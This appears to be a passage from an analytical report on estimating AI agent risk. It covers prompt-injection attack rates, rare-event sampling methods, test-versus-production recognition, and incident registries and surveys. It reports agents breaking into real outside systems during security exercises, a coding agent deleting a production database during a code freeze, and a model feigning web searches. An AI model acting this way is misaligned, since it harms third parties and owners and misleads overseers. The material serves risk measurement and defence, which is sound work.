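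A rate of 0.1% could also mean that one attack in 1,000 works every time and the rest never do. In that case, repeating a failed attack is useless, but an attacker who tries all 1,000 is certain to succeed. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to run each scenario several times and report the results by scenario.

Real results seem to fall in between. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts with the same 17.8% chance would have reached 78.6% after about eight, so some attacks must have been much harder than others. With safeguards, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

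Newer models resist attacks better. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 2.0% rate would rise to 74% after 1,000 attempts if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, but it would stay at 2% if 2% of the scenarios were vulnerable and the others completely secure.

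### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare coding agents in July 2026. The test had 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. The counts in brackets were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and mode | Attack success rate |
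|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% (0 of 720 for each) |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review mode | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

If 720 independent attack attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. But if an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, repeating it adds little evidence. The result is then closer to 72 failed attempts, one per scenario, and the upper bound is about 4%. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which bound is more accurate.

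The same uncertainty affects the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 42 failures in auto-review mode could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. If they came from five, a different set of 72 scenarios could easily have produced half as many failures or twice as many.

The test is better evidence about the Claude models than about auto mode. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. That left auto mode almost nothing to prevent, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance. Codex's auto-review had a much clearer effect, since successes fell from 137 to 42.

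Anthropic paid for the comparison and sells the products that did better in it, though it did not see the scenarios beforehand. Both agents used the same browser integration from Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at "high". OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and that version might have scored differently.

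The test used a fixed set of attacks optimised against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the comparison faced attacks designed for a different model. An attacker targeting a particular company can do better by studying the model that company uses and rewriting an attack each time it fails. An attack success rate of zero on a fixed set doesn't measure the risk from this kind of attacker.

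Anthropic's own July test of Opus 5 also found no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. Counting each scenario as one trial, that gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the attack success rate. Neither result covers later models such as Opus 5.5.

### Forecasting from ordinary traffic

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. The most direct evidence on how far other tests can do so comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two ways of forecasting how often a new model would misbehave after release. One was a common type of safety test, made up of real prompts that had caused trouble before. The other, deployment simulation, has three steps:

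1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a third model grade the replies and count those that fall into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour.

After the release, the researchers applied the same grading to real conversations with the new model. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, they checked the predictions for each type of misbehaviour that had become at least 1.5 times more or less common. Simulation had predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is barely better than chance. Across all 20 categories, which also include deceiving the user, simulation was correct 84% of the time.

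Simulation was less reliable at predicting the size of a rate. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and production. Overall, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well as simulation. Simulation was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories, though it did better in those where the rate changed substantially.

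In the study, the rate for the typical category varied more while a single model was in use than it changed between one model and its successor. OpenAI adjusted its system prompts and other settings during that time, which may explain some of this variation. Even so, a company that compares the month before an update with the month after could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update.

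These forecasts concern single replies in ChatGPT. Agents are harder to simulate because the result of each tool call depends on files and services that may have changed since, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the coding agent Codex and had another model imitate the tools' responses. This model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool calls. When a model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Convincing simulations are therefore possible, at least for a company with such detailed records.

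The invented company could replay part of last month's work in this way before each update. If 0.1% of consequential actions are dangerous, 10,000 replayed actions would contain about 10 dangerous ones, or 20 if the new model doubled the rate. That sample is large enough to detect a large change in common failures, but serious incidents are far rarer. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

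### Failures too rare to sample

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate the probability of failures that ordinary tests almost never produce. These methods rely on language models generating text partly at random. A model that refuses a harmful request in one test might comply with the same request once in 10,000 tries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest test queries to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. They estimate the probability p of a harmful answer to each test query, take the ten highest values, and fit a straight line between −ln(−ln p) and the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to the larger number of queries expected in deployment.

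Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have about a 0.6% chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

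When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries and real queries are of the same kind, so it can't predict the risk from a new style of attack. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the riskiest in the test.

Importance sampling makes a rare failure more common in testing, then corrects the estimate for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal signals to create a deliberately unsafe version. They weight each of that version's answers by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

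For example, suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each of these is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original model. Each then counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, so the estimate is 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the original model were tested directly, 500 tries would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. They also found that harmless changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request does not reliably predict the probability for similar ones.

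A third approach splits one very rare event into a series of less rare steps. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do this without altering the model. The method interrupts the model several times while it is writing and devotes more of the remaining effort to responses that seem to be heading towards harm. Here is how it would work with 100 responses and invented numbers:

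1. At the start, each of the 100 responses has a weight of 1%.
2. After a few words, 96 responses look harmless and four look suspicious. The method draws 50 copies from each group and divides the group's total weight equally among them. Each suspicious copy now has a weight of 4% ÷ 50 = 0.08%, and each harmless-looking one has 96% ÷ 50 = 1.92%.
3. The model continues all 100 responses. Five of the 50 suspicious ones now look clearly dangerous, with a combined weight of 0.4%. The method again draws 50 copies from these five and 50 from all the rest. Each dangerous-looking copy has a weight of 0.4% ÷ 50 = 0.008%.
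4. The model finishes writing. Two of the 50 dangerous-looking responses turn out to be harmful, and none of the others do. The estimate is 2 × 0.008% = 0.016%, or 1.6 in 10,000.

At that rate, 100 ordinary responses would have less than a 2% chance of including any harmful ones. In this simple case, the estimate is also the product of the three steps' percentages (4% × 10% × 4%). The estimates are correct on average however the method groups the responses, because the original model writes every word and each group keeps its total weight. But poor grouping makes individual estimates almost useless. When Liu and colleagues grouped responses at random, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero.

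The gain with good grouping was modest. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation. By the researchers' measure, the best version of the weighted-ensemble method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision. About a million ordinary samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 per 100,000. The weighted-ensemble method averaged 1.29 per 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.00, so a single run could still be badly wrong.

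Other researchers have tried related methods on even rarer events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but only for a single next word or word fragment in models with one to four layers. *SCARCE* (2026) adapts a similar method to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained small models to produce rare outputs, then corrected for the change, as in importance sampling. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of a typical event's estimates were within about a factor of 16.

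These tests of rare-event methods all measured text, mostly single responses. None estimated the chance that an agent will cause harm after hundreds of tool calls, although Yang, Mittal and colleagues give agents as the reason for their work. Long sessions are difficult for importance sampling because the weights multiply from step to step. If the altered model's probabilities differ from the original's by 5% at each of 100 steps, always in the same direction, the final weight differs from 1 by a factor of more than 130. Each tool's response adds further uncertainty. The Codex study covered agents acting over many steps, but it counted failures directly, so it couldn't measure the rarest ones.

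Most companies can't use the importance-sampling methods on their agents because they rent models from a developer and have no access to the models' internals. They could ask the developer for estimates made with these methods and a description of the requests used to produce them.

### When an agent misjudges where it is

The same command can be harmless in a test and destructive in production, so an agent's test results depend partly on whether it can tell a test from production, and on how it behaves when it can't.

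In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins described earlier, in which a misconfiguration had connected security exercises to the real internet. The September assessment added the fourth. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret on a fictional company's system.

| Model | How it interpreted its surroundings | What it did |
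|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Mostly called the real internet a simulation | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised its mistake |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Downloaded and changed users' records |
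| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated outside machines as part of the exercise | Tried to abandon an impossible task, failed, and broke into an outside system |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test. The UK AI Security Institute had given the model internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration.

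Anthropic first described the three July incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

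Making a test more realistic doesn't necessarily make the agent more careful. The researchers replayed the session from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its plan only when a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

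Opus 4.7 was more likely to stop when told it lacked permission than when shown evidence that the company was real. It continued to interact with the real company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding a business registration record hardly changed that figure, but a banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. A company can apply this by clearly marking its live systems and stating in each task which systems the agent may use. The effect of such reminders may fade, however. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

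Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed that the models might behave this way. The company had never tried a security exercise that combined signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since built one. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

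These percentages are not forecasts for production, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. In every harmful run, the model also correctly took at least part of the situation to be fake. A model that behaves recklessly because it recognises a test may be more careful on a live system.

The opposite error is also possible, since a model might behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had a detector based on GPT-5.2 classify complete records of that model's behaviour. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from production. The rate for simulated deployment was much closer to the production rate. A company can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because recognising a test can make a model's results look either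 better or worse than its behaviour in production.

### What one benchmark leaves out

A test can also miss a risk because none of its scenarios covers it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely known prompt injection benchmark, with a catalogue of publicly reported agent failures and vulnerabilities. The catalogue divides agents into 12 attack surfaces, the kinds of system through which something can go wrong.

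| Attack surface | InjecAgent cases |
|---|---|
| Enterprise assistants | 434 |
| Browser agents | 434 |
| Coding agents | 186 |
| The other nine, including agent memory, plug-ins and systems of several agents | 0 |

In every InjecAgent case, an attacker plants an instruction in a tool's response. The catalogue, however, contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which caused real harm. They include destructive commands and material that an agent published without being asked. An agent could pass all 1,054 InjecAgent cases and still delete a production database because it misunderstood a request.

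InjecAgent was designed to test prompt injection, so leaving out other failures isn't a flaw in itself, but it becomes a problem if a company uses the score as a general measure of security. The count of three surfaces also depends on the judgement of Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, because they had to decide which real product each of the benchmark's tools most resembled. They warn that the number of records in the catalogue shouldn't determine which tests to write first, since public reports don't show how common each failure is.

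The 1,054 cases also overlap, because they pair each of 62 attacks with each of 17 user tools. An agent that resists an attack in one tool may well resist it in the other 16. Treating the cases as independent would therefore make a clean result look more certain than it is, as with the repeated scenarios in the Trajectory Labs test.

Other benchmarks have a related limitation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and found that 34 run in a sandbox and 26 offer only a constrained set of tools. Sandboxes are necessary for dangerous tests, but they exclude much of what makes an action harmful in production, such as a colleague who relies on a file the agent deletes.

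Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for failures that involve no attacker by varying the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and the options for recovery. For example, the invented company could give its purchasing agent two suppliers with nearly identical names, or ask its coding agent to free up disk space when the only large files belong to someone else.

### Using a fixed set of tests

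Monthly and quarterly tests are most reliable for finding regressions, cases where a new version fails and the old one passed. To find them, the company has to test both versions on the same scenarios with the same tools, permissions and grading.

The invented company's agents failed 12 of 400 scenarios last quarter. Suppose they fail 22 after an update. If the company treats the two results as separate samples, a rise at least this large would happen by chance about one time in 25. Now suppose a comparison by scenario shows that 11 changed from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. If the update had made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and at least 11 of the 12 would be new failures only about three times in 1,000. The comparison by scenario is much stronger evidence of a regression and gives engineers 11 cases to examine.

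Results by scenario can reveal new weaknesses that an improvement in the overall success rate would hide. When Apollo Research retested Claude Code's strengthened monitor on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

A fixed set of test scenarios gradually becomes less useful. Once the agents pass every scenario, the test can't detect further improvement, and engineers who know the scenarios may fix those cases without fixing the general problem. The company could keep some scenarios secret from the engineers and add new ones each quarter. It should report results for old and new scenarios separately, because otherwise a lower pass rate caused by harder new scenarios would look like a decline in security.

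A company can't convert a test's failure rate into an expected number of incidents unless it knows how often similar situations occur in production. If 3% of hostile emails succeed in the test, a company that receives ten comparable emails a month should expect 0.3 successful attacks a month, and one that receives 1,000 should expect 30. Companies rarely know how many such emails they receive, and attackers can change both the number and the quality of the emails.

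Williams and colleagues recommend recording forecasts before a release and checking them afterwards. The invented company could do this on a small scale. Before each update, it would write down whether its tests predict a rise or fall in each kind of policy violation, then compare the predictions with the following month's figures, using the same monitor and rules. With only a few updates a year, the company would learn slowly. If the predictions are right only about half the time, it should stop using the tests to forecast violations in production and keep them for finding regressions.

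## What do public incident records and company surveys add?

A company has too few incidents to learn quickly from them alone, so it makes sense to look at what has happened elsewhere. Public catalogues and company surveys describe many ways agents fail, but they don't provide a rate that the invented company could compare with its own.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, used earlier to check what InjecAgent leaves out, is a catalogue that Kumar and colleagues compiled up to September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. A curator merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. Each record has a retrieved source and a supporting quotation. The team excluded another 52 leads from the statistics because they lacked this support.

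The registry separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. One example of realised harm is from July 2025, when a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists this as demonstrated capability because no source documented harm to a customer.

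In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues say this percentage describes their collection, not the risk of deploying an agent. The table adds up their published figures and shows why.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 56 | 44 |
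| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Almost three-quarters of the records come from people who looked for weaknesses and published them, usually before anyone was harmed. A single security research site supplied 75 records, none with realised harm. Without that site, the share of records with realised harm would be 31%. If the site had published twice as many such findings, the share would be 20% without any agent being safer.

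The registry also can't give an incident rate, because it doesn't count the agents that ran without trouble. People seldom report a safeguard that worked, and for 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how any safeguard performed. The incidents also differ greatly in scale. A malware campaign with thousands of victims and the deletion of a single database each count as one record.

### Autonomy and harm in the registry

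Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants, 8% of those about agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These shares don't establish that autonomy makes agents several times more harmful, because the differences may partly reflect where the records came from. The next table splits the same 336 records by source.

| Level of autonomy | All records | Attacks and failures in use | Disclosures and demonstrations |
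|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Most of the pattern disappears within each of the last two columns. At every level of autonomy, most attacks and failures in use involve harm, while researchers' findings hardly ever do. The overall percentages differ mainly because attacks and failures make up 56% of the records about fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those about assistants. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

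This adjustment doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. If autonomous agents cause more incidents, that would partly explain their larger share of events in real use, and the adjustment would hide it. Researchers may also prefer to study assistants, which are widely available. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many agents are in use at each level of autonomy and, ideally, comparing similar agents doing the same work with and without approval.

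The curator assigned autonomy labels based on how independently the agent acted in the event, not what its settings allowed. An agent that could have acted alone but stopped to ask would therefore receive a lower label.

### A rising total of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is an older and broader catalogue, in which human editors review reports of AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%.

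The rise shows that people documented more harm and near-harm, which matters to anyone who has to deal with the consequences. It doesn't show whether AI became riskier to use, because use and reporting may also have changed. If reporting stayed the same and the use of AI doubled over that year, the rate of incidents per use fell by 22%, but if use grew by less than 55%, the rate rose. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures, in which case the total could have risen even if the number of events didn't.

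The collection method also has a large effect on incident counts. The OECD's monitor, which automatically gathers news stories in several languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Stanford HAI notes that the database's manual process produces better records but favours English-language media and prominent cases. The database's editors also keep adding incidents from earlier years, so a fair comparison uses totals taken on the same day.

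Much of the database has little relevance to a company that runs agents. The 2025 examples that Stanford HAI describes are a chatbot's hate speech, romance scams with deepfake videos, and fake shopping sites, none of which involved a company's own agent misusing its tools.

### Surveys from 8% to 95%

Surveys have a known denominator, the number of people who answered. But surveys published in 2026 put the share of companies with an agent incident anywhere from about half to 95%, and one with a stricter definition found that 8% had had any AI incident.

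Most of the sponsors sell products for securing or managing agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, ran one survey for Zenity, described in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). It announced another, for Token Security, five days later (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of companies that Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, ran for Cequence Security. The highest figure comes from the security vendor Trellix and appears in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026).

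Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, published two surveys. Its *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) describes the method of the first, and DIGIT's *Half of firms report AI agent security incidents* (2026) covers the second. AvePoint, another software vendor, presents its survey in *The State of AI 2026*, and Enterprise DNA gives that survey's sample and its figure for agents. The news outlet VentureBeat ran its own survey, republished as *The agent security gap*. The 8% comes from a survey by Stanford's AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey.

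| Survey | Sample | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index and McKinsey, 2025 | Business leaders in several regions | Any AI incident, under an OECD definition that requires harm | 8% |
| EMA for Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders, firms with 1,000 or more staff | An agent acted outside its scope, with measurable impact | 29% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
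| Gravitee, November 2026 | 900 senior technology leaders, UK and US | An agent-related security or privacy incident "experienced" | 52% |
| VentureBeat | 107 firms, self-selected | An agent incident or near miss | 54% |
| EMA for Cequence | The same 202 | An agent acted outside its scope, near misses included | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | An agent-related incident | 65% |
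| Gravitee, December 2025 | 750 technology leaders, UK and US, firms with 250 or more staff | An incident "experienced or suspected" | 88% |
| AvePoint | 750 IT leaders worldwide | An agent-related security breach | 88% |
| Trellix | 600 security chiefs, firms with more than 1,000 staff | An agent "or other autonomous system" linked to an insider incident | 95% |

### How much the definitions explain

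How a survey defines an incident can change its result by tens of percentage points. In EMA's survey of 202 people, 29% reported measurable impact and another 36% or so caught a near miss before it had any. Counting near misses as incidents therefore raises the rate from 29% to about 65%.

Gravitee's two figures also differ by 36 points. Gravitee (2026) counted firms that had "experienced or suspected" an incident, while DIGIT's account of the later survey mentions only incidents that firms had experienced. This change in wording is a more likely explanation for much of the drop than a real decline, though the two samples may also have differed. A real decline would mean that incidents became much less widespread in under a year, even though the share of organisations with more than 150 agents more than doubled between April and November.

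The Cloud Security Alliance's two results, 47% and 65%, are harder to explain. They come from surveys of IT and security professionals about the past year, conducted only a few months apart. Between random samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points. However, neither sample was necessarily random, and each survey's sponsor helped write the questionnaire.

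Company size also affects the results, because each survey measures whether a firm had at least one incident. Suppose every agent has an independent 1% chance of an incident in a year. A firm with 10 agents has about a 10% chance of at least one, and a firm with 200 agents has about an 87% chance. A survey of large firms will therefore produce a higher percentage than a survey of small ones, even if their agents are equally safe.

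This effect probably explains part of Trellix's 95%. Of the survey's 600 respondents, 587 had an insider incident, and on average AI or other autonomous systems accounted for 28% of these incidents. If each incident independently had a 28% chance of involving such a system, a company with ten incidents would have a 96% chance that at least one did. Pogorelec points out that the 95% doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious.

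Differences in definition and sample could plausibly explain most of the spread between half and 95%, since wording alone may change the result by more than 30 points. Comparing separate surveys can't establish the exact effect of wording, so a researcher would have to give different versions of the question to randomly chosen halves of one sample to measure it.

Whether the invented company had an incident could depend on the question or definition used. Suppose its only notable event in a year was the change to a supplier's bank details, which a clerk caught before any payment went out. The company would answer yes to the questions about experienced or suspected incidents and about acting out of scope, but no to the one about measurable impact. Under the OECD's definition, it would probably have had no incident.

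### What sponsors and respondents contribute

A company that sells security for AI agents benefits when incidents look common. Without falsifying anything, it can ask a broad survey question, such as one that includes suspected incidents, and put the largest resulting number in the headline.

Zenity's survey contains an example of the last step. Only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions, and 53% said this happens "occasionally or sometimes", in the Cloud Security Alliance's words. Zenity's chief executive described violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That description applies "routine" to everyone who didn't answer "never", including the 39% who gave some other answer.

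A survey can be accurate even if its sponsor has an interest in the result. The Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data in both of its surveys, and Gravitee published a figure much lower than its previous one. The true share could be higher than some surveys suggest, because respondents can report only what they know about. In Token Security's survey, 68% of respondents were confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year.

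Better monitoring can also make a company look worse. According to DIGIT, in Gravitee's second survey financial firms had comparatively strong controls but also the largest share with an incident, 66%. They may have riskier agents or notice more incidents.

Some published figures appear inconsistent. DIGIT reports that 58% of respondents had to revoke an agent's access during a live security incident, although only 52% had experienced an agent-related incident in the past 12 months. The 58% may cover a longer period or only some of the respondents, and a company can't use the figure without knowing which.

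### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

A shared reporting system could produce better records than surveys do. On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft for one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the draft as an opening proposal for public comment.

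According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report three kinds of incident:

- An AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system continues to probe a production target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Reporting would be required regardless of intent. Under the draft, a belief that the environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it", so the break-ins during Anthropic's security exercises would qualify.

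The three kinds of incident are narrower than this report's definition. For example, an agent that deletes its own company's database harms its owner, but it does not enter anyone else's system or leak anything. The invented company would have to count such losses separately.

| Deadline in the draft | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
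| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on the repairs |

A company that adopts these deadlines internally has to decide when to start counting. The invented company took 19 days to find one of its events. If it had counted from the day of the event, it would have missed the first three deadlines before it knew about the event.

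Those who report incidents would have no special legal protection, whereas aviation reporting gives reporters limited immunity from penalties. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a claimant's lawyer could request the same logs that a member preserved for SAFE. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report as little as possible, especially about near misses that left no victim to notify. However, Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share.

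In August the draft had not been formally adopted and had no governance structure, and Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance. Even if companies adopt SAFE widely, its totals will depend on who joins and what they choose to report. The products the Linux Foundation lists, such as reusable tests and detection rules based on recurring failures, would be more useful than the totals.

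### Legal reporting duties

Existing laws often require companies to report incidents based on the kind of harm, regardless of whether an agent caused it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In the US, a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after they judge it material.

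Other laws deal with AI directly. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It also creates a reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but the EU has been revising the timetable for these rules. California's SB 53 (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. These AI laws place most of the duty on developers, so a company that rents a model for its purchasing agents is more likely to have to report under data protection or securities law. Lawmakers keep amending these rules, so the company should check which ones apply on the date of an incident.

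### What a company can use

Nobody can tell a director how the invented company compares with the "65% of firms" in a headline. A company with no recorded incidents could be safer than average or worse at noticing incidents, and it may define an incident differently from the survey.

Public records are more useful as a source of test scenarios. The first three events below are in the registry, and Pogorelec describes the fourth.

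| Public event | A test for the invented company |
|---|---|
| A coding agent reportedly deleted a production database during a code freeze | Announce a freeze in a test environment, then assign a task that seems to require a database change |
| Researchers made an assistant leak data by means of a crafted email | Send a test inbox an email with hidden instructions |
| Copilot returned the contents of private code repositories from its cache | Make a test document private, then ask an agent what it contained |
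| An agent researching medicine spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal | Ask a research agent for figures that are behind a test login page |

The company can't tell from the number of similar records which test to run first, so it could start by testing for the events that its own agents have the permissions to cause.

The registry's definitions are also worth adopting. For each event, the company could record whether anyone suffered real harm, whether the agent acted or a person acted on its output, and how the event came to light. When the evidence doesn't settle a question, the entry should be "unknown", because a later reader might take a blank harm field to mean that there was no harm.

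SAFE's list of evidence can serve as a checklist for the invented company's logs. In Gravitee's second survey, only one organisation in eight could fully reconstruct an agent's actions from 30 days earlier. Whether or not that share is accurate, the company can run the same test by picking one agent and one day from last month and checking how much of the agent's work its staff can reconstruct.
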